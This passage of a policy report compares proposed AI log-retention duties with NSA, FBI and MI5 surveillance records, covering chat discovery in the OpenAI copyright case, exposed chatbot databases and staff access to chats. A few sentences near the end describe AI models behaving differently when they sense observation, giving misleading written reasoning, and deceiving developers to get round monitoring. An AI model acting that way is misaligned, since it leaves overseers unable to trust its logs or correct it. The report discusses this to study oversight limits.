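The news organisations separately asked for chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that they requested 120 million logs in July 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, and they accepted that number for the time being. In October OpenAI proposed instead that it search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

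OpenAI said its new proposal would protect users better, but the proposal would have let OpenAI choose the search terms and decide what counted as a match, so the news organisations could not have checked whether anything was missing. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that even chats unrelated to the news organisations could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

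Wang relied on three protections for users: the sample's small size compared with the tens of billions of stored logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the data. If OpenAI had 20 billion logs, the sample would be one in a thousand. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that an earlier case about secret and possibly illegal wiretaps was different because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

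The sample covered chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted and temporary ones, according to Anderson Kill, a law firm. It therefore did not include the deleted chats preserved in 2025. Anderson Kill also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how thoroughly the company had removed identifying details. Experiments by Lermen and colleagues showed that a language model can sometimes identify people from text even without their names.

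In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The purpose was still the copyright dispute, but this was more than four times the earlier 20 million logs.

In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports the organisations' claim that an employee's testimony contradicted what OpenAI had said about its ability to search its data. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, adds the allegation that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised chats before the lawsuit began to measure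 how often its models infringed copyright.

If that is true, OpenAI had already used people's chats in much the same way as the news organisations proposed, which weakens its argument that a large sample was impractical. The privacy objection remains, because users may trust OpenAI with their chats without trusting a newspaper's lawyers. In early November 2026 the case was still awaiting a ruling on whether the judge could decide it without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

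### Chats as evidence against their users

In the copyright case, the chats are used to study ChatGPT, but in other cases lawyers and police use chats to learn about the person who typed them. *The Washington Post* found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The total is probably higher, because much evidence never becomes public.

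A teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, saying their services had contributed to his social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one conversation he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. He later settled with three of the companies and dropped his claim against Meta. His lawyer said the chats had not affected the outcome.

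In Florida, OpenAI itself contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend. Local police found that he had sent her anonymous messages, and said the chats made his threats more credible. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation. This use is easier to justify than the first because it may have protected someone from violence.

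OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, which is few for a service as large as ChatGPT but over four times as many as a year earlier. The figure excludes many chats used as evidence, because police often find conversations on a suspect's phone without asking the company. A limit on company storage would not prevent police from finding chats this way.

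Users have also challenged OpenAI's own use of their conversations. In September 2026 two of them filed a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies had reviewed millions of chats without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

Similar disputes could arise over research. Suppose a mathematician uses an AI company's coding tool on an unpublished proof, and the company then publishes one like it. If the company denied reading the prompts, a record of who had opened them could help test the denial, but it could not show whether anyone there had heard about the work in conversation.

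### What made new uses more likely?

The cases differ in secrecy, wording, length of storage and who held the records.

| Records | Secret? | Permitted purpose | Kept for | Held by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA phone records | Until 2013 | Terrorism, for searches of the full collection | Five years | NSA |
| DEA phone records | Throughout the programme | Drug investigations | Two years | DEA |
| Section 702 messages | The law was public, but many search rules were not | Foreign intelligence | Generally five years | Intelligence agencies and FBI |
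| Australian metadata | No | Investigations by listed agencies, alongside an older and broader law | Two years | Phone and internet companies |
| ChatGPT chats preserved in 2025 | No | Legal obligations | No fixed end date | OpenAI |

Vague wording contributed to several of the new uses. Officials interpreted "relevant" broadly enough to cover the nation's phone records, and Australian councils used the phrase "authorised by or under law" to bypass a list Parliament had written to exclude them. A law requiring AI logs "for safety" could be read just as broadly, since safety might cover a biological weapons plot, a stalking case or a faulty refund agent. But clear wording was not enough at the DEA, which promised in its subpoenas to use the records only for drug enforcement, because no outsider could enforce that promise.

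Secrecy helped questionable uses last. The DEA's collection ran for 20 years, and parallel construction kept it out of court papers. In Australia, the companies could at least tell Parliament who was asking for data. That publicity led to a recommendation for repeal and a government promise to carry it out, though it did not prevent the new uses and has been slow to end them.

Long retention gives officials and litigants more material for purposes nobody planned. In Australia, 79 percent of reported requests were for data no more than three months old, and only 6 percent were for data more than a year old, yet everyone's records remained available for other uses throughout the second year of storage. Retention length alone does not explain the differences between programmes, however, because the NSA kept its records longer than the DEA and used them more narrowly.

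Central storage made sharing easy for the DEA, which could answer another agency's request from its own database. But the NSA also had a central store, while Australia's records stayed with many separate companies and dozens of unlisted bodies still requested them. Company storage doesn't guarantee openness either. In a programme called Hemisphere, a phone company searches its own records of billions of calls for American police. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General published many of the details only in March 2025, after the DEA had reconsidered which needed to stay secret.

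## Did the controls on access work?

Controls on access to surveillance records often failed, sometimes for years before anyone outside the agency noticed. From 2006 to 2009, the NSA checked Americans' phone records daily against thousands of numbers that had never met the required standard of suspicion. The FBI searched foreign intelligence data for information about protesters, political donors and members of Congress. Its compliance improved greatly under new rules and closer checks by the Justice Department, but one of its tools let staff run searches that nobody counted. AI companies publish far less about who reads stored chats, and their best-documented failures are databases and web pages that strangers could open.

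### The NSA's alert list

The FISA court allowed the NSA to search the call records only with numbers that met the court's suspicion standard. But the NSA also kept an alert list of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared this list with the newly arrived call records and notified analysts of any match. In mid-January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11 percent, had met the standard.

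If one of the other 15,900 numbers matched, an official had to approve it before contact chaining could start, but the court's orders did not allow even the initial comparison. According to *In re production of tangible things*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case, Judge Reggie Walton found on 2 March 2009 that most of the numbers were not connected to an authorised investigation.

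The court had approved the programme repeatedly without knowing this. Since August 2006 the NSA had wrongly told the court in its reports that the numbers on the alert list met the standard. The comparisons also contradicted sworn statements by several officials. The NSA explained that its staff had thought the standard applied only to records already archived, not to new ones as they arrived. Walton rejected this reading, which would have made the standard optional. The NSA also admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

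Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. They did not know that their searches included that database.

Walton wrote that the NSA had violated the privacy rules so often that this part of the system "has never functioned effectively". He let the agency keep collecting records but required it to get the court's permission for each number it searched, except to deal with an imminent threat to life. The NSA reviewed the whole system and created the post of director of compliance. That September, the court let the agency approve numbers itself again. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Walton let authorised analysts share results with other trained NSA staff in October. He was still concerned that some of the permitted searches could expose Americans who were not under investigation.

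The alert list did less harm than 15,900 unauthorised contact chains would have, but it still undermined the programme's main safeguard. The court had let the government collect nearly everyone's records on the understanding that analysts would search them only with suspicious numbers. For almost three years, the judges supervised a system that differed from the one the government had described to them.

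### Mistakes and misuse inside the NSA

An internal NSA audit from May 2012 counted 2,776 incidents in the previous year in which the agency had broken privacy rules or court orders. The audit covered only the agency's headquarters and other sites around Washington. *The Washington Post* published the figures in August 2013, using a document from Snowden.

An NSA official responded that the agency ran about 20 million searches a month, which works out to one incident for about every 86,000 searches. This comparison is flawed, partly because most incidents were not faulty searches. The largest group, 1,904 incidents, concerned foreign targets whose phones had entered the United States. A single incident could also affect many people. In one, the NSA had kept 3,032 files of phone records that the FISA court had ordered it to destroy. In another, the NSA intercepted a large number of calls from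 Washington because a programming error confused the city's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20.

Deliberate misuse was much rarer in the agency's records. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Grassley of 12 confirmed cases since 2003, several of them involving staff who had spied on partners or former partners. On his first day with access to the system, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A routine audit caught him four days later. A woman who suspected her husband of an affair looked up a foreign number she had found in his phone. These employees used other NSA surveillance systems, and none of the cases is known to have involved the Section 215 phone records.

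The 12 cases are a minimum. Auditors can spot an analyst who searches for an American email address without a reason, but they may miss one who invents a plausible reason. Some of the cases became known only because the employee confessed, sometimes during a lie-detector test.

Snowden posed a different problem because, as a system administrator, he maintained computers that held secret material and could copy files without asking an analyst for them. A congressional committee later estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents. They included private messages as well as descriptions of programmes. In 2014 *The Washington Post* reported that he had given it about 160,000 email and instant-message conversations that the NSA had intercepted under Section 702. Nine out of ten of the account holders were not the agency's targets. Officials had denied that he could obtain such messages.

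Even people who think Snowden was right to expose the surveillance can see his ability to copy the material as a failure of access controls. An administrator with other motives could have copied the same conversations and sold them. The rules about seeds, hops and written reasons applied to database searches and did little to restrain administrators.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

In 2025 the FBI could search Section 702 messages from about 3 percent of the foreigners targeted. Each search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting it will, and be narrow enough to avoid retrieving much else. The rules once made an exception for searches about ordinary crimes.

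From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers reviewing samples of the FBI's work found a growing number of violations. The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes improper searches in 2020 and 2021 for members of Congress, people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, people suspected of involvement in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

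Many of these violations came from two features of the software. A "batch job" let staff search for thousands of names at once with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. The system also included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, a default the FBI chose to reduce the risk of missing a threat. Like the NSA's 31 analysts in 2008, some FBI staff searched intercepted messages without knowing it.

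The FISA court had already ruled in 2018 that the FBI's practices did not comply with the Fourth Amendment. The FBI responded in 2019 by making staff choose a reason from a drop-down menu before they could read the results of a search for an American. The court later doubted that a menu choice counted as a factual reason, and in 2021 it described the problems as "substantial and persistent".

The more effective changes began in mid-2021. The FBI excluded Section 702 data from searches by default, required a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs, and made staff write their reasons for searching in their own words. In 2022 it began requiring special approval for searches concerning politicians, journalists and religious groups. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American in advance. It also required the Justice Department to audit each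 of these searches within 180 days.

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures are counts of search terms, and the legal definition of an American includes companies. One investigation of foreign hackers accounted for most of the increase in 2021, so that year makes the later fall look steeper than it was. Even so, the FBI reported about 99 percent fewer searches in 2025 than in 2020.

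*Compliance rates* also improved. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82 percent of sampled searches from 2020 and 2021 met the legal standard, as did 96 percent of a later, smaller sample. In the first year under the 2024 law, the Justice Department reviewed about 9,089 logged searches for Americans and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Of the violations, 68 failed the legal standard itself. The inspector general reports that 37 of these were typing errors, 13 were searches without the agreed limits, and 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. Most of the other violations were searches that no lawyer had approved in advance.

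The national averages don't show how compliance varied among FBI field divisions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) lists reviews of 17 divisions, where 0.9 percent of the searches examined failed the legal standard. In one division, 46 of 396 searches failed, or 11.6 percent.

#### Did staff become too cautious?

Some officials worried that the decline in searches had gone too far. They told the inspector general that staff were avoiding useful searches because of the paperwork, the repeated audits and the fear of "FISA jail", as some called losing access after a mistake. But none of the staff who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody had systematically studied why searches had fallen. The decline could reflect better judgement, excessive caution or both.

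FBI searches of Americans' data then rose by about a third in 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Searches in the sensitive categories grew much faster, from 227 to 839. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the FBI said the likely causes were operational need and greater familiarity with the rules, but it had not formally studied the increase. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told colleagues that the FBI had refused to explain the increase, and presented it as evidence of political abuse. In the first year of full audits, the Justice Department found no sensitive search that failed the legal standard, though nine lacked the required approval.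 That weakens Wyden's inference, but the published audits do not cover most of 2025.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

Auditors can review only the searches that the system recorded. The 98.6 percent rate is therefore the share of logged searches for Americans that followed the rules, and it doesn't cover any searches missing from the log.

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers visiting an FBI office noticed a tool called the participants filter. It worked as follows:

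1. An FBI employee ran a search, which the system logged, and received a set of intercepted messages.
2. The filter listed the people who had communicated with the foreign target.
3. The employee picked one of them, who might be an American, and saw that person's messages with the target.

The FBI had treated this last step as sorting results that the employee already had. After six months, the department concluded that it was a new search for the chosen person. The software had never required a reason or a lawyer's approval at that step. It also had not recorded when anyone used the filter, so nobody could reconstruct how often staff had used it to look up Americans since the tool became available in 2014.

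A small number of missing searches could change the published rate considerably. Suppose that in the year of the 9,089 logged searches, staff also used the filter 1,000 times to look up Americans. Each use would have broken the rules on approval and written reasons:

- logged searches only: 8,962 of 9,089 complied, or 98.6 percent
- with the filter: 8,962 of 10,089 complied, or 88.8 percent

The figure of 1,000 is invented, and the real number could be much lower or higher. The example shows only that a high compliance rate cannot make up for an incomplete log.

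The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff judged the filter's risk to privacy minimal, because it nearly always returned messages that the employee had already retrieved lawfully. The Justice Department thought that most uses would have met the legal standard if anyone had checked. Both points are reasonable, but selecting one American and reading everything that person wrote to a foreign suspect is different from scrolling through the suspect's messages, and the approval rule exists to make staff justify that selection.

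The Board's conclusion also carries less weight than its earlier findings because its staff wrote the 2026 report when the Board had only one member, and the Board never voted on it.

The full audit covers searches that FBI staff mark as concerning Americans, so it would also miss a mislabelled search unless reviewers caught the error. In one quarterly report from December 2024, the government listed 2,275 searches marked as concerning Americans and another 56 that reviewers found staff had wrongly marked as not concerning Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court concluded that the FBI still needed to keep more accurate records.

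The FBI switched off the participants filter in early 2025. It later changed the software to log each use and prompt users with the usual questions, and turned the filter back on with the Justice Department's agreement.

### The secret ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the FISA court issued an opinion that remains secret and is known publicly only through press reports, politicians and campaign groups. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, cites reports that the FBI had been using another filtering tool without following the 2024 rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. If so, all three agencies' published search counts for 2025 are too low.

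The court nevertheless renewed its approval of the surveillance for a year. It barred the agencies from using filters to examine the messages of particular people who had been in contact with foreigners, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Demand Progress, a campaign group, said the government had not preserved an audit trail of the searches. Wyden told senators that the opinion described "serious abuses", and sent them a classified letter with the details.

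Without the text of the court's opinion, nobody outside government can tell whether the court found a technical disagreement over the meaning of "search" or something worse. The government declined a request from the Intelligence Committee's leaders to publish the opinion by 15 May. According to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which relays a report in *WIRED*, the legal deadline for releasing it passed on 13 September. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that it was still secret eleven days later. On 24 November, the privacy group EPIC sued for its release.

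Congress had to decide on Section 702's future while most of the public evidence about it was out of date. It let the law lapse on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and that the court's approval from March reportedly runs for a year. The old rules and the court's supervision still apply to those orders. If Congress does nothing before March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target.

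Supporters hoped to restore the law before the new Congress met in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds planned to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that by 20 November Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pressing for a vote before the new Congress met.

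The law that required the Justice Department to audit every logged search for an American set that duty to expire by 20 April 2026. The inspector general had urged the department to continue the audits regardless. The alternative was to rely on the FBI's own audit office, which had more than a dozen vacancies and lost its senior post in 2025.

### Records that nobody deleted

A time limit on storage protects people only if the deletion software works. In November 2020, a coding error in an update to an FBI system stopped it from automatically deleting old emails and chats that had no attachments. The FBI kept about 72.4 million items too long, some from Section 702 and others from different kinds of surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reports that staff opened 130,514 items after their deletion dates and passed on information from them 193 times. The FBI eventually deleted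 all but 380, which it still needed for lawsuits or for recalling information it had shared.

MI5 stored data from intercepted communications and other surveillance in a computer system it called a "technology environment". In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that from late 2014 to April 2019, MI5 had seriously failed to follow the legal rules on reviewing and deleting this data. MI5 could not be sure what data the system held, who had copied it or whether it had been deleted on time.

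Senior MI5 staff had known of the risks for years. The independent commissioner who inspects the agency learned of them only in February 2019, when MI5 told him. He said the agency was now, in effect, in "special measures", a British term for the close supervision of a failing school or hospital. Meanwhile, MI5 had continued to apply for warrants on the basis that it was lawfully handling the material it collected, and home secretaries had continued to approve them. The tribunal held that the Home Office had received enough warning by December 2016 to ask more questions, but the tribunal did not cancel the warrants or award damages.

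These failures matter for any proposal to keep AI logs for a year and then delete them. British law set detailed rules on deletion and had a senior judge check compliance, yet MI5 broke the rules for more than four years, even though it had strong reasons to protect such sensitive data. Deletion would be even harder for a company holding billions of chats, with copies in backups, safety systems and research datasets.

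### Exposed AI logs

Since the start of 2025, researchers and journalists have documented many exposures of AI conversations. Most involved basic security mistakes and required no sophisticated attack.

| Service | When it became public | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot | January 2025 | A database with over a million lines of logs, including chats and secret keys |
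| McHire, a recruitment chatbot used by McDonald's | July 2025 | Up to 64 million records of job applicants' details and chats |
| ChatGPT | July 2025 | About 4,500 shared chats in Google's search results |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot | August 2025 | More than 370,000 shared chats in search engines |
| Bondu, a talking toy for children | January 2026 | More than 50,000 transcripts of conversations with children |
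| Chat & Ask AI, an app that resells access to several companies' models | Early 2026 | About 300 million messages from more than 25 million users |

The security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. The McHire researchers guessed that a test account used "123456" as both its username and password. Once logged in, they could change an applicant's reference number to see someone else's record. In both cases the companies closed the gap soon after researchers reported it.

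The numbers measure how much a stranger could have read, not how much anyone stole. The McHire researchers looked at only a few applicants' records. The exposures also had more than one cause. ChatGPT users had created links to their conversations and ticked a box that let search engines find them, though some clearly had not understood what this would do. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. *Forbes* reported that Grok's share button made chats searchable without warning users.

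McHire is the example closest to the logs that the EU's AI Act will require, because recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. Its records covered job applicants who had little choice about using the chatbot. The largest exposure in the table came from a small app company that used models from larger developers. A retention duty limited to the biggest AI companies would not force such a company to store more, but the EU's duty could apply to small firms that sell or use high-risk systems.

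A company that protects its chats well can still lose metadata about its users through a supplier. In November 2025 OpenAI said that an attacker had stolen data about some of its business customers from Mixpanel, an outside company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or answers.

#### Who inside the companies can read chats?

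Staff and contractors at AI companies read some conversations to investigate abuse or improve the models. In August 2025 *Business Insider* reported that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot had seen users' names, phone numbers and explicit photographs. Meta said it had strict policies on who could see personal data. Human reviewers at OpenAI had read some of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats.

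The reports show that many people may see a chat that its author thought was private, but they do not prove that anyone broke a rule, because this kind of access may be entirely permitted. The main AI developers do not appear to publish how many conversations their staff open, how many of those views break company rules, or how many employees they discipline. The public therefore has less evidence about staff access at AI companies than about the FBI's searches, even though the FBI's figures have gaps.

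### Who found the failures?

Reviewers from outside the unit that ran a system discovered several of the worst problems, often by asking how its software worked.

| Failure | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| NSA alert list | 2006 to January 2009 | Justice Department lawyers asked about it after an NSA briefing |
| FBI's improper mass searches | At least 2016 to 2021 | Justice Department lawyers reviewed samples of searches |
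| FBI participants filter | 2014 to early 2025 | Justice Department lawyers saw it during an office visit |
| MI5's storage system | Late 2014 to April 2019 | MI5 told the independent commissioner |
| DeepSeek's open database | Probably weeks | An outside security firm scanned the company's public systems |

The Justice Department is independent of the FBI's investigators and the NSA's analysts, but it is part of the same government and defends both agencies in court. Its lawyers still found problems that the agencies had missed or had not recognised as violations. The department's Office of the Inspector General credits internal and external oversight with exposing the FBI's failures and prompting the reforms. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but the new default setting, which the department ordered, probably prevented more improper searches than any later audit did.

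The FISA court had more power but less information. It could restrict the NSA in 2009 and demand changes at the FBI, but it depended on the government to report its own violations. Judges repeatedly approved the phone programme while the alert list was running. The government released the 2009 rulings to the public only in September 2013, after Snowden's disclosures and a lawsuit.

Controls worked most clearly when they changed what the software allowed. Staff could no longer search intercepted messages by accident once the FBI changed the default setting, and improper large batch jobs nearly disappeared once a lawyer had to approve all large batches. Written rules did much less when the software didn't enforce them, as with the alert list and the participants filter. The FBI's improvement also depended on continuous logging, review and legal pressure, some of which was weakening in 2025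 and 2026.

Outsiders have found exposed AI databases because anyone can test whether a website is open to the public, but they have no similar way to find out whether an employee with a valid password has read a stranger's chats.

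## Where does the comparison fail?

The comparison with the NSA's bulk collection of phone records is weakest for logs of models that developers use internally, which contain little about the public, and strongest for consumer chats. AI oversight is also meant to check companies and their systems, not to find suspicious people. But stored chats are more dangerous than call records because they contain what people wrote, and AI can now analyse all of it. For some AI logs, the records that regulators require stockbrokers, airlines and banks to keep are closer precedents than the NSA's programme.

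### The argument and its missing step

As an argument, the comparison runs as follows:

1. The NSA kept records on a whole population without suspicion, and a law requiring AI logs would make companies do the same.
2. Such records expose people's private lives.
3. Governments put earlier stores of records to new uses, and officials searched them improperly.
4. Therefore, governments will misuse compulsory AI logs too.

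The history is accurate, but the conclusion follows only if AI logs resemble the earlier databases in the ways that led to misuse. Saying that the logs "will" be misused is also too strong. The NSA largely limited its use of the full phone collection to counterterrorism, and an American database of share trades now holds less personal data than its designers planned. A more defensible conclusion is that misuse is likely enough for legislators to plan for it, though how likely depends on the kind of log.

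| Question | Consumer chats | Business agents' actions | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the records cover people without suspicion? | Yes, every user | Yes, including people who never chose to use AI | Mostly employees |
| Would they expose private life? | Yes, often more than call records | Depends on the agent's task | Rarely, apart from employees' work |
| Do past misuses resemble the likely ones? | Closely | Partly | Only loosely |

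#### Who is in the records?

A duty to keep all consumer chats would differ from bulk collection only in that a company would hold the records instead of the government. The company would store everyone's conversations because a few might matter later.

Logs of AI agents can include people who have never used the service. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and campaigners. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the campaign group CDT, said there that an agent connected to someone's email, work messages or browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login details. Users may not realise how much the agent can access, and the people who wrote to them have even less reason to expect that access.

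Login details in an agent's log create a danger that call records did not, because a thief who finds a working password can open the account, not just learn whom someone called. Other agents handle almost nothing personal. One that reorders warehouse stock, for example, may record only product codes and prices. A single rule for all business agents would therefore be too strict for some or too weak for others.

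For internal deployment, the absence of suspicion matters less. Regulators routinely inspect businesses they do not suspect of anything, and a model repairing training code has no private life to expose, although the engineers who instruct it do. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. Forty-seven percent said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". The survey recruited participants online from many industries, so the figure may not hold for AI developers, but it suggests that employees need protection when a regulator requires fuller internal logs.

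#### Would the same misuses happen again?

Lawyers have already obtained consumer chats for purposes the users never expected, and companies have left such conversations open to strangers. Misuse of business logs is less well documented, although the exposed McHire database shows that job applicants' details can leak in the same way.

Internal logs of AI interactions have no history comparable to that of the NSA's records. The most likely new uses are by managers judging their staff and by rivals seeking trade secrets through lawsuits. These are real harms, but they fall on a company and its employees, who know about the logs and can often negotiate over them, whereas the NSA's records covered people who did not know the programme existed.

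### Watching the machine or watching the user

The NSA searched phone records to find people, which is a different task from overseeing AI systems. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, defines oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring their behaviour in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

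Laws on AI incidents mostly reflect this focus. Sidhu and colleagues compare several legal definitions. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system leads to harm such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 covers events such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control, if either results in injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring. To investigate most of these events, a regulator needs to know what the system did and how the company responded, but often does not need the user's name.

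This difference weakens the comparison, but a log's purpose alone does not limit what people can learn from it. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish visibility *over* an organisation, which lets outsiders see how it works, from visibility *through* it, which lets them see its customers and other people. The same record can provide both. In their survey, 41 percent of respondents said their organisations recorded information about users, and 29 percent said the same about other organisations' employees. Only 18 percent agreed that possible reuse of the data was a concern.

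Some AI safety work is also about users. A developer that wants to know whether its model helps people make biological weapons has to look for people asking for that help. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that seven explicitly described monitoring users. The claim that oversight is about the AI rather than its users is therefore more convincing for failures such as loss of control than for deliberate misuse.

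An AI model may behave differently when it has signs that someone is observing it, whereas a phone company's equipment records a call in the same way whether or not anyone plans to inspect the record. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

A complete log can still accurately record which files a model changed or which payments it made, but an investigator may draw the wrong conclusions from it. A year of good behaviour under obvious monitoring is weak evidence of how the model would behave unmonitored, and the model's written reasoning may also be misleading. A regulator could intrude heavily on privacy and still end up with false confidence in the system.

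People also adapt to record-keeping. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described staff altering large amounts of data to meet performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Anyone inspecting internal logs therefore has to consider whether the people, as well as the model, behaved differently because they were being recorded.

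### Do companies keep the logs anyway?

Supporters of a retention duty can point out that AI companies already keep many logs for their own purposes. Of the 11 frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed, six clearly described monitoring models' outputs and five were vague about it. Anthropic's framework mentions keeping logs when monitoring requires it. These documents don't cover everything the companies do, so they may log more than this.

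The point works only for a short retention period. Suppose a chatbot handles the same number of conversations every day and normally deletes each after 30 days. A duty to keep them for a year would multiply the number in storage by about 12 (365 ÷ 30). The company would have kept each conversation for 30 days anyway, but a thief or an official could now reach far more of them at once.

A duty to keep logs would also shift some decisions about storage and product design from companies to the state. O'Shaughnessy told the Global Network Initiative that these decisions affect what data governments can obtain and whether they can link it to a particular user.

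Keeping the logs with the developer is still an important difference from the NSA's programme, because an official who has to ask for records leaves a trace outside the government, and the developer can object. But phone companies also kept call records for their own reasons, and the NSA still obtained a copy, so company storage provides this protection only if a rule forbids bulk transfers.

Supporters can also argue that the NSA's programme was secret, whereas Parliament or Congress would debate an AI logging law in public, giving voters and courts a chance to challenge it. But Congress passed Section 215 in public too, and its interpretation was secret. Public debate would offer similarly little protection against AI logging if regulators could later issue secret orders or adopt secret definitions of "safety".

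### When software can read everything

During the Vietnam War, a US Army programme monitored civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups. According to Just Security, it used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Staff numbers limited how many people the Army could watch, because someone had to attend the meetings and write the reports.

Language models remove much of that limit. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per attempt. At that rate, an agency could try to identify 100,000 anonymous authors for $100,000 to $400,000. This task differs from infiltrating a protest group, and many attempts would fail, but the cost would no longer restrict a government to a small number of targets.

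Older surveillance software typically matched records that shared a name, phone number or other identifier, and analysts first had to sort the information into categories. A language model can take in reports, posts and transcripts without that sorting. Scott (2026), who directs surveillance work at the privacy group EPIC, argues in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that governments will no longer be limited by the need for people to sort data by hand.

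A store of chats is more dangerous now than it would have been in 2013, because an AI model could classify every author by religion, health or likely vote without an analyst first choosing a suspect.

It could also make mistakes on the same scale. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. Newer models may judge their own accuracy better, but officials still have a reason to trust an alarming answer, since they may expect more blame for ignoring a real threat than for investigating a harmless person.

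AI analysis can also reduce intrusion. A regulator could have software check a million logs for failed safety filters and report only the total, so that no official reads a conversation. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the software is told to look for, because the same system could also list likely protesters.

#### Buying records instead of demanding them

The US government can already analyse large amounts of personal data without a retention law, because it buys the data. Agencies take the view that the warrant rule in *Carpenter* applies when they force a company to hand over data, but not when they buy it. Just Security describes reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by more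 than 100 billion records a day.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. The purchases Just Security describes involve location and internet data, not chatbot conversations. A logging law could still leave a similar gap if it required a warrant for compelled access but let companies sell the logs, because an agency might then buy them without a warrant.

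### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, this kind of analysis became the subject of a public dispute. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude on classified systems under a contract that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use".

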